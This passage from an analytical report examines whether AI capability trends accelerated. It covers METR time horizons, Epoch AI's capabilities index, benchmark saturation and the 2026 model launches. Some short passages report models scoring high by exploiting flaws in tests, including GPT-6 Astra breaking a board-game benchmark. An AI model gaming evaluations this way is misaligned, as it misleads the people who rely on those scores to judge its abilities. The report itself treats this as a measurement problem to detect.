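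METR's tasks could produce a similar effect, because 66 of them are single steps that take people 30 seconds or less, while the longer ones need many such steps. A small improvement in accuracy per step raises the success rate more on the longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten in a row 35% of the time, and at 95%, it does so 60% of the time. Steady progress could therefore have started to look faster as models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

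The join between short and long tasks does not explain the timing of the apparent speed-up very well. GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of about 36 seconds and GPT-4 one of about five minutes, so the best models' time horizons already exceeded the length of the short tasks by March 2023. When Kwa and colleagues left out the short tasks in an early analysis, the time horizon doubled about every six months over 2023 to 2025, but about every three months for 2024 models alone. The apparent speed-up therefore does not depend on the join, although these estimates rest on very few models.

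Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. The best models crossed most of this range between GPT-4 and late 2024, when the chart steepened. Part of the rise could therefore reflect small gains in ability that produced large gains in measured task length.

Yet when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability from the tasks it completed, without converting the result into human time, the estimates almost matched METR's original curve. The easy stretch therefore seems to have had little effect on the overall trend. Their calculation assumes that a given gain in ability raises the odds of success by the same factor on every task, which the argument about short and long tasks disputes. Each reply addresses only one of the two faults.

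WeirdML V2, a single test, showed no bend, which would be expected whether the speed-up came from a changing mix of benchmarks or from training that does not raise scores on this test. Close agreement between the trackers does not settle the question. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, but this would be true whether the two measures shared a real trend or a distortion. A shared artefact could well have exaggerated the speed-up, but it is a less convincing explanation for all of it, because METR gives every model the same tasks and the faster trend remains when the short ones are removed.

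### The problem of the scale

A broader objection is that no measure of AI capability has equal units. In the ECI, the distance between two models depends on the S-shaped curve that turns scores into points. Another curve might fit the scores equally well but stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another, which can turn a straight trend into a bent one. Similarly, progress in METR's data looks explosive on a linear axis in hours and nearly straight on a logarithmic one. On this view, the apparent doubling of the pace may result from the choice of scale rather than a change in AI progress.

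Some of the evidence uses only the order of the models' scores and their dates, so stretching the scale would not change it. In Epoch AI's data, no non-reasoning model passed o1-mini until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. None had reached o1's score by the end of the series, and the uncertainty ranges of o1 and GPT-4.5 do not overlap. This evidence supports a jump between September and December 2024 that put reasoning models months ahead of non-reasoning ones.

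The claim of a lasting acceleration is more open to doubt, because it compares the size of gains at different points on the scale. The prediction test gives it some separate support, since a forecaster who kept using the old trend line after 2024 would have kept predicting scores that were too low, however much capability a point on the ECI represents. That is enough for forecasting the next models' scores, but not for claiming that AI is becoming more intelligent at twice the former rate.

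### Gains in mathematics and programming

The three metrics that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI notes that companies have targeted these fields, and that a program can check the answers, which suits reinforcement learning. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

WeirdML V2 is also a programming test but showed no speed-up, so the subject alone cannot explain the speed-up seen elsewhere. Tools, repeated attempts and close similarity to the training tasks may matter as much as the subject.

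Kwa and colleagues have some evidence that the gains extend beyond the tidiest tasks. They rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. However, the average task had only 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight, while they estimate that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. All of these tasks also had answers that a program could score. The four metrics provide almost no evidence of whether progress sped up in 2024 on work that needs human judgment to assess, such as legal advice or management.

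## How trackers registered the new models of 2026

By 2026 the ECI and the time horizon were both in regular use, so that year's launches are a fairer test of the trackers than the 2024 speed-up. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Outsiders took nine weeks to establish that it was well ahead of the trend in computer hacking, and they never settled whether it was also a jump in general ability. In November, Epoch AI published an above-trend score for Claude Fable 5.2 two days after its release, but one score could not show whether the pace of progress had changed.

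### Mythos Preview at its announcement

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company had first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. On 7 April, six weeks later, it announced the model but gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software, so they could find and fix security flaws. METR had tested an early version in March but did not publish a result until May.

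Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview, was the first to say publicly that a trend had broken. It compared the model with its own earlier models on the AECI, an in-house version of the ECI that adds private benchmarks and unreleased models. When Anthropic fitted lines with a breakpoint to the scores, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (a factor of 4.28) with the break at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

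Both estimates of the new pace reflect the same high score, Mythos Preview's. Nine days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line through its earlier models, which rises by 13.6 points a year. Spread over the 134 days between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, those 5.8 points add about 16 points a year to the slope. Spread over the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, they add about 35. The ratios of the new slope to the old are then roughly 2.2 and 3.6, close to the ones Anthropic got from its full fits. If Anthropic had announced a model equally far above the line a full year after Opus 4.6, the ratio would have been only 1.4.

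At Anthropic's earlier pace, 5.8 points is about five months of progress, which is a safer way to put what anyone knew in April.

The index's name also caused confusion, so Anthropic revised the card a day after publication to clarify that its scores came from an internal version of the index, not Epoch AI's public one. Anthropic also said that the gains were above its previous trend but attributed them to causes other than AI speeding up its research, a conclusion it held with less confidence than for any earlier model.

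### What METR could measure

Readers began estimating the size of the jump on the day of the announcement. In a discussion of *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* on the forum LessWrong, one person had a method for converting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, into time horizons. Mythos Preview had scored 93.9%, and another reader calculated that this implied a time horizon 5.7 times that of Opus 4.6 after 61 days. That is a doubling every 24 days, compared with METR's latest figure of 4.3 months. But the method's creator had never published it, because nobody knew the maximum score a perfect model could achieve on the test, and without that number the derived time horizons "could really be anything".

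METR's own estimate was much less dramatic. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports it as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results can greatly change an estimate in this range. METR therefore gives no precise figures above 16 hours.

METR's interval covers a factor of 6.5, or 2.7 doublings, which is almost a year of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. It also includes Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours. At the same pace, a model released two months after Opus 4.6 should reach 16 or 17 hours, so "at least 16 hours" fits both steady progress and a large jump. The forum's factor of 5.7 would put the model at about 68 hours, above the top of the interval, but METR had tested an early version rather than the one partners received.

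The choice of statistical model adds further doubt. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) reports that most reasonable changes to the method lower the 50% time horizons of recent models and often raise the 80% ones.

METR maintained that its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. If so, the result is some evidence against an enormous jump, at least in the early version, but it cannot be used to tell a jump of a few months from none. METR published its update with much longer tasks on 20 November, more than seven months after the announcement.

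### Why opinion split over hacking

Anthropic's strongest claims were about cybersecurity, and outsiders contradicted each other on the subject for two months. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, matched Mythos Preview on various tests. The Decoder relayed a report that GPT-5.5 did slightly better on simulated attacks against company networks, and that smaller models had comparable abilities.

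Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), dated 11 June, traces much of the disagreement to a mix-up between two versions of the model. Some testers had scored an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, but partners received a much stronger version in April. The sceptics were often right about the version whose scores they had seen, but the evidence changed when the UK's AI Security Institute and others tested the April version.

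The first benchmarks used for the comparison were also nearly saturated. On Cybench, which has 40 tasks, a model that solves 39 and one that solves all 40 differ by only 2.5 percentage points, however much better the second model is. CyberGym tests whether models can crash programs using descriptions of 1,507 known flaws. Epoch AI found about 5% of those descriptions too vague for a fair test, so the practical maximum score is below 100%.

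Harder tests appeared only after the announcement. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and gives credit for each of 16 steps towards full control. ExploitGym tests them on 898 flaws and gives credit only if the model can run any code on the target. These tests showed gaps between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that the older ones could not.

### Seven months ahead in one field

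Epoch AI combined about fifteen such benchmarks into a Cyber-ECI, using a modified form of the ECI's method. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. Because GPT-5.5 came out 16 days later, Mythos Preview's lead over it was about three and a half months of progress rather than four. The two intervals overlap, so the lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the lead over the trend.

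Some choices behind the index probably make the jump look too small. Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability in SCONE-Bench, Anthropic's test on programs that control cryptocurrency, so the test gives only a lower limit on the model's ability. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Epoch AI had to leave this result out because the UK institute had not published the average number of steps completed.

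Other features could make the jump look too large. Many of the scores came from AI companies, including some that Epoch AI read off published charts. And Epoch AI examined cybersecurity because Anthropic had just singled it out. A model that is on trend overall will usually be ahead in some fields and behind in others, so measuring the field where it looks best tends to exaggerate the general jump. The lead in cybersecurity still matters to hospitals and banks whose software needs fixing.

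Even within cybersecurity, the benchmarks mostly measure one skill, turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance at finding flaws. The number of reported software flaws rose sharply after April, but so did spending on searching for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already scanned.

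Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a modest improvement on the Preview, on 9 June, two days before Epoch AI published this assessment, so the assessment no longer described Anthropic's best model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access, first predicted that attackers would get comparable abilities within six months, and later said that this timeline had accelerated significantly. Nine weeks is more than a third of even the original six months.

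### The case against a general jump

Opus 4.7's score suggests that Mythos Preview was not the start of faster progress in general. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, scored only 1.0 point above the company's old AECI line, within the margin of error. If all of Anthropic's models had already begun to improve faster, it should have scored higher. However, Anthropic released it only nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, so it had little time to benefit from any help the stronger model gave the company's researchers. Its score is therefore weaker evidence against an acceleration that was about to begin.

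Mythos Preview may also have been unusually large. Leaked information described a new class of Anthropic model, larger and more capable than the Opus class, and a commenter on LessWrong argued that a sudden increase in size and training compute should put a model above the trend. The gain in capability would still be real, but the increase in size suggests it was a one-off, because Anthropic can't move up a size class every two months.

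The AECI's private benchmarks are another reason for caution, because Anthropic may work hardest on the abilities it measures itself and outsiders cannot rerun those tests. The public ECI would have been a useful check, but Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 have no ECI score for Mythos Preview. The Cyber-ECI could include Mythos Preview because a model with enough cybersecurity results does not need a general score.

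On Anthropic's scale, Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points above Opus 4.7 and about 8 points above Opus 4.6. Those two models scored 155.9 and 155.0 on the public scale. If a point is about the same size on both scales, Mythos Preview would have scored between 160 and 163 on the public one. The public trend line stood at 159.5 on 7 April, and Epoch AI's expected range for the next record extended to just over 164. By this rough estimate, the model was one to three months ahead of the industry-wide trend, which is well within normal variation.

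The conversion is crude because the two scales use different tests, but it points to a real difference between the two comparisons. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, and Opus 4.6 was about two points below the industry's trend line when it came out. Part of Mythos Preview's improvement therefore only brought Anthropic level with its best competitors.

Scores from the following months are also evidence against a lasting acceleration in public models. If the ECI record had risen at 1.86 times its earlier pace from 7 April, it would have reached about 169 by mid-August, or about 181 at 4.28 times. The actual record was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had scored in June, two points below the old trend line. Anthropic's ratios would therefore have been a poor forecast of public models' progress that summer.

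### GPT-6 Astra and its changing score

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early autumn, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on ExploitBench. In June, ExploitBench was one of the new tests hard enough to tell the best models apart.

Trackers disagreed about how big an advance GPT-6 Astra was. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI score of 166, against 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of about three and a half months of progress. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 for software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol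 on the general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but made significant gains on the company's index for coding agents.

Astra set a new record on the ECI but showed almost no improvement on the other general index. Both results can be correct, because the indices contain different tests and Astra had improved more in some fields than in others.

The testing software can matter as much as the choice of test. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored up to 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps. Anyone who compared the higher score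 with an older model's score on the standard software would mistake a change in test conditions for a jump in capability.

In November Bogaart and colleagues gave Astra's ECI score as 169, three points higher than Lee's figure. Epoch AI had just switched to the Bayesian method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average and did not notably change any frontier model's score. New test results may account for some of the rise, since Epoch AI refits the index as they come in.

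The revision raised the score from 166, which is on Epoch AI's trend, to 169, which is between one and three months ahead of it. That trend, calculated from data of 1 September, ran from about 165 at the start of that month to 167.5 at the end of October. Both scores are within the expected range. Whether Epoch AI should have raised an alarm at the launch has to be judged by the score of 166, because the revised score did not yet exist.

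### How far ahead Fable 5.2 was

Claude Fable 5.2 is the clearest candidate for a general jump in 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to 9 November and describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so Anthropic can offer it to everyone. That wider access removed the main obstacle testers had faced in April. Two days after the release, Epoch AI reported an ECI score of 174, five points above Astra's.

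Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June, almost exactly on the trend line, and Fable 5.2 was released 153 days later. At the old pace of 14 points a year, the record should have risen 5.9 points in that time, to 168.4. Fable 5.2 scored 5.6 points higher than that, a lead equal to 4.8 months of progress at the old pace.

Fable 5's 90% interval extends about three points in either direction, and Fable 5.2's is probably similar. If the two errors are independent, the error in the difference is the square root of 3² + 3², or about 4.2 points, which puts the lead between 1.4 and 9.8 points, or roughly one to eight and a half months. Measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the whole lead, but ordinary scatter around the trend might, since the score was only at the upper edge of Epoch AI's forecast range.

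The method changed between the two scores, which adds to the doubt. For every point the change raised the older scores, the lead shrinks by about 0.9 months.

| Starting point for the old pace | Expected score on 9 November | Lead of Fable 5.2 in points | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 at 162.5 | 168.4 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Epoch AI's trend line from 1 September data | 167.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
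| Fable 5, if the update raised it by one point | 169.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Fable 5, if its score rose by three points, as Astra's did | 171.4 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The last row is pessimistic, since Epoch AI found that the new method did not change frontier scores much. The row with a one-point rise is more plausible, and four months ahead is still notable. Tim H objects that the new scores are sensitive to how Epoch AI handles perfect results. This matters more for the best models, which now get perfect results on recent tests, as Astra did on ExploitBench, than for the older models that define the trend.

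From June to November, the record rose by 11.5 points, or about 27 points a year, nearly double the earlier pace. This calculation has the same weakness as Anthropic's ratios in April. Bogaart and colleagues noted that AI might be speeding up AI research but cautioned that the score was "just one data point".

A second high score soon followed, from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names it and Fable 5.2 as the top two models on the ECI. A strong result from another company makes it less likely that Fable 5.2 ranks so high because of a lucky set of tests, but it adds little evidence about the slope because the two models came out in the same month.

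Users had mixed impressions of how much the higher scores mattered. Hong tested six models, including the top two, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but worth choosing for difficult, complex or long tasks. This is compatible with a real jump, since a stronger model has more room to do better on hard tasks, but it also means that an ordinary user could easily miss the jump.

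### Delays after launch

Trackers now publish first scores quickly when a model is public. Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results for Fable 5 on 9 June, the day the model launched. After the first reasoning models came out, it took six months for a score to appear on a measure with a trend, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported a firm finding only after 15 months.

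The table counts only statements by outsiders, so Anthropic's own announcement that Mythos Preview was above trend does not appear as a detection.

| Model | Release | First outside score on a measure with a trend | First outside statement that the trend had changed | Delay from release to statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 19 March 2025, METR | 19 March 2025, METR, as a possibility; December 2025, Epoch AI, as a finding | 6 months; 15 months |
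| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, partners only | May 2026, METR | 11 June 2026, Epoch AI, for cybersecurity only | 9 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026, Artificial Analysis | None; its ECI score was on trend | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early autumn 2026 | Autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI | None; its first ECI score was on trend | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | By 11 November 2026, Epoch AI | 11 November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues, for a score above trend but not a changed pace | 2 days |

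The nine-week delay for Mythos Preview becomes 15 weeks if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff first used the model. Epoch AI could have shortened only part of that delay by working faster, because outsiders also needed access to the right version and tests hard enough to measure it. Fable 5.2 was open to everyone from the first day, which helps explain its much shorter delay.

The two-day report counts as a catch if the reader wanted to detect a possible jump, but not if they wanted to detect faster progress. Epoch AI's staff said promptly and publicly that a model had scored above the trend. They did not say that progress had accelerated, and they had too few scores since the summer to justify saying so.

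## Studies of the tests: ceilings, missing models and chosen scores

A tracker can miss a jump when the best models already score close to a test's maximum, because even a large improvement then adds very little to their scores. A model may also be missing from the public record, or be listed with scores that its developer chose. Some of these faults hide a real jump, and others can create the appearance of one.

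### How a ceiling hides a gain

The ECI formula shows how quickly a test stops being useful. The table applies it to a hypothetical 400-question test with the difficulty and slope that Epoch AI gives for ARC-AGI. It shows how the score changes when models of three different strengths each gain six ECI points, about five months of progress. The last column divides the rise in the score by its standard error, the typical size of chance variation. Researchers usually want a ratio of at least two before they treat a difference as real.

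| Capability before and after | Score before | Score after | Rise in percentage points | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 to 152 | 53% | 80% | 27 | 8 |
| 156 to 162 | 90% | 97% | 7 | 4 |
| 166 to 172 | 98.7% | 99.6% | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The strongest model improved as much as the weakest, but its score rose by less than one percentage point, which could easily be luck.

Faulty questions lower the ceiling further. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of questions, so no model gets credit for them. A perfect model then scores 95%, which the formula converts to a capability of about 159. The gain in capability from 166 to 172 raises the score from 93.8% to 94.6%, which the formula converts to a gain of less than one ECI point, or about three weeks of progress.

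A combined index such as the ECI reduces the problem by including harder tests, but only if someone has built them and run the new model on them. Even hard tests may soon become too easy, as GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench showed.

### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined how common saturation is among 60 text-based benchmarks, taken mainly from AI developers' reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are also approaching the highest level any model has reached. If the scores are close together but well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation, because a better kind of model could still pull ahead.

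Their measure compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. For a test with n questions, the steps are:

error = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / error

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the top five models is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

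The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on the √n in the first line. The usual formula for sampling error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the results. For a test with 400 questions and top scores of 95% and 91%, their index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. Dividing by n lowers it to 0.007, which counts as very low, because the gap of four percentage points is then more than two standard errors. When they divided by n for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

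The index also doesn't account for how far the scores are from 100%, so the 29 may include benchmarks whose scores had stagnated below that. If the top five models all score about 40%, a much better model could still score 80%, and the jump would be visible. So probably fewer than 29 of these benchmarks would have hidden a jump. But models have improved since then. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as a test that had resisted saturation, and by Epoch AI's figures a model with an ECI of 170 should score more than 99% on it.

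The study also tested whether common design choices help prevent saturation. Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, but only eight of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice did not help either. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but the two groups differed in age overall, so the effect is hard to isolate.

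Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the difference could be due to chance. Even among those less than two years old, 43% were saturated, so a new test may not stay useful for long. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a lower index for the same gap.

### METR's shortage of hard tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but the task set limits what METR can measure. Understanding AI explains that, to estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and harder ones it can't. If a model completes almost every task, METR can give a lower limit for its time horizon but has little basis for an upper one.

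METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. METR had enlarged the set in January, but METR (2026) acknowledged that even then the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks.

Time-horizon estimates became much less precise between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was released less than three months later. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. The upper bound is about four times the lower bound for Opus 4.5 and more than 12 times for Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, the Opus 4.6 interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to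 a nearly saturated task set and adds that many of the human completion times for long tasks are guesses.

Results also became more sensitive to the analysis. METR (2026) found a mistake in its statistical model, and correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, which is more than a month of progress. Earlier models' results changed less, so the mistake had also made the trend look slightly steeper than it was.

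METR added Mythos Preview to its public page on 8 May 2026, and Metavert found no later update when it checked on 6 October. In the meantime, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says its page is not a complete record of the most capable models, but a reader who relied on it would have had no new evidence of a jump for five months.

In METR's capability update of 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues extended the old measure with much longer tasks. The update's title describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (roughly tenfold a year), compared with about every four months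 (roughly eightfold a year) on the earlier chart.

The difference between those two rates is too small to establish that progress has accelerated, particularly since the tasks changed. A rough check also points to steady growth. If the time horizon was 12 hours in early February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached 40 hours, about a working week, in mid-August, a few weeks before GPT-6 Astra came out.

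Very long tasks add uncertainty because timing people on them is expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR has therefore estimated the human time for some tasks in its new set. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons as tasks get longer, so readers can check whether human time still tracks difficulty for AI. The November update has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics.

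METR's data are still much better for measuring the pace of progress than the ability of one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Individual time horizons were less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress.

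The doubling time holds up because an error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same amount doesn't change the slope of the trend, though an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given the hardest tasks to its best people. If it did, its time estimates for those tasks are too short, and progress has been faster than the chart shows.

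The pace is measured well enough that a lasting doubling of speed should eventually be clear, because the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 1.8. But a one-off jump equal to three or four months' progress could remain hidden in the uncertainty about a single model.

The new tasks that need judgment leave models plenty of room to improve, but when every attempt at a task fails, METR cannot tell whether the newest model came closer than the one before. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Gradual improvement at designing evaluations could look like a jump when a model produces the first useful one.

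### Models missing from the public record

Restricted access can hide a jump completely. Epoch AI's September 2026 table of ECI scores has no entry for Mythos Preview, which would have scored between 160 and 163 by the rough estimate in the previous section. If 160 is right, a public model, GPT-5.5 Pro, passed it 16 days after the announcement. If 163 is right, no model in the table had reached that level by September, almost five months later.

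Missing models can also create a false acceleration later. If companies always released their models three months after finishing them, the public trend would be three months late but have the right slope. If they then cut the wait from three months to nothing over half a year, the public would see nine months of progress in six. The ECI would appear to rise by 21 points a year instead of 14, even though the companies' actual rate of progress hadn't changed. If the wait grew longer, a real acceleration could look like steady progress.

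Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. Its score was on trend, so it shows no clear sign of such a catch-up. One release is not enough to rule out the effect, and companies do not usually publish the dates needed to check for it.

Missing scores matter as well as missing models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Anthropic's models did better on programming tests, and worse on mathematics, than their general scores would suggest. If the first results for a new Claude model come mainly from programming tests, its early ECI score is likely to be too high. If they come mainly from mathematics, a jump may go unnoticed until more results arrive. The mathematics gap was under one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so this error may be getting smaller.

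### Choosing the best result

Developers decide which of their own scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. They found that a few companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

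Part of the benefit is luck. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about two standard deviations too high on average. A company that starts picking the best score can therefore appear to make a jump. If it does this for every model, all its scores are too high by a similar amount and its trend is unaffected. Testing 54 variants instead of 27 would add only about 0.3 standard deviations. In practice, variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain is real if the company releases the one that scored best.

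Ho and colleagues found a gap in the ECI between benchmarks that developers had reported and the rest. The gap equals about two and a half months of progress at the pace in their simulations, but it could be due to chance. Selective reporting could therefore plausibly cause a false jump in the ECI, but the evidence that it has done so is weak.

Lucky or targeted gains are more likely when a test has few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most for the models of the time. Completing one or two more would raise a model's time horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were cybersecurity exercises or machine-learning projects, which companies had their own reasons to train for. That training could produce an apparent jump in general ability even if a company wasn't trying to influence METR's chart.

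### Public questions and private ones

Models can score higher on a public test because its questions, or similar ones, were in their training data. Comparing open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones gives an idea of the size of this effect. In spring 2026, the best open models were four to six months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private benchmarks.

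The comparison measures how long an open model takes to match a closed model's score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several score thresholds in September 2024, and the Chinese open model DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. A tracker that used only public tests would make a new open model look about four months more advanced than a tracker that used only private tests would. This difference is as large as many of the jumps that trackers are meant to detect.

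Training on test questions may not explain the whole difference. The private benchmarks include more reasoning puzzles, and open models may be worse at these. Testers who want to keep their questions secret run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly and lower their scores. METR, for instance, has to find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no data.

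This is consistent with the finding that private tests saturate as often as public ones. Saturation depends on whether the best models' scores are close together, and the scores on a public test can all be inflated and still be spread out. Scores on a private test can also be close together without being inflated.

For the frontier as a whole, the risk of a false jump is greatest when a new public test starts to influence training. Developers can prepare models for the test only after it is published, so some of the rise in scores from earlier to later models comes from that preparation and not from general progress.

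### Different testers and different tools

Two testers can get different scores from the same model. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, ARC Prize reported about 69% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation got 63% and 79%. Both testers found a 16-point gap between the models, but comparing one tester's score for Opus 4.6 with the other's score for GPT-5.5 would give a gap of either 10 or 22 points.

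The choice of software and computing budget can have a much larger effect, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. METR tries several kinds of software on a small set of practice tasks and uses what suits the model best. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. This makes METR less likely to miss a jump because a new model was badly set up. But if testers learn to get higher scores from models each year and do not retest the old ones, some of the apparent progress in AI will come from the testers' own improvement.

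A model can also get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR searches for such cases with automated tools and has several people review the suspicious ones. Epoch AI had the same problem with a board-game benchmark, which GPT-6 Astra broke in a creative way, according to Stewart's October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Without a manual check, such a result could look like a sudden jump in ability.

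### Tests built from current failures

People who write a new benchmark often keep only the questions that current models get wrong. This leaves room for scores to rise, but it also makes the next model look better than it is.

A benchmark built from tasks that a model failed can show a jump even when ability hasn't changed. METR found that, on tasks close to its time horizon, GPT-5 always failed about a third and had mixed results on another third. Suppose a benchmark's author starts with 300 such tasks, runs GPT-5 once and keeps the tasks it fails. She keeps the 100 that it always fails and, if its chance of success on the mixed ones is 50%, about 50 of those. GPT-5 scores 0% on the finished benchmark by construction, but if she ran it again, it would complete about 25 of the 150 tasks and score about 17%. A new model of exactly the same ability would also score about 17%, which would look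 like a breakthrough.

The author can fix this by rerunning the old model on the finished test and publishing that score. A second bias would remain, because the tasks would still match the weaknesses of the model she used as a filter. An equally capable model from another company may therefore do better.

Changing an existing set of tasks can also alter the measured pace. *METR Time Horizons* treats a much faster estimate of progress as the main news from METR's enlargement of its set in January. The old headline figure was a doubling every seven months, while the new data implied a tenfold increase per year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. Much of the difference may be real progress, because the new figure covers a later period. The November set, which has much longer tasks, also gives 3.6 months, which is some evidence that the faster pace did not come only from the January tasks.

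### What independent testing and audits can repair

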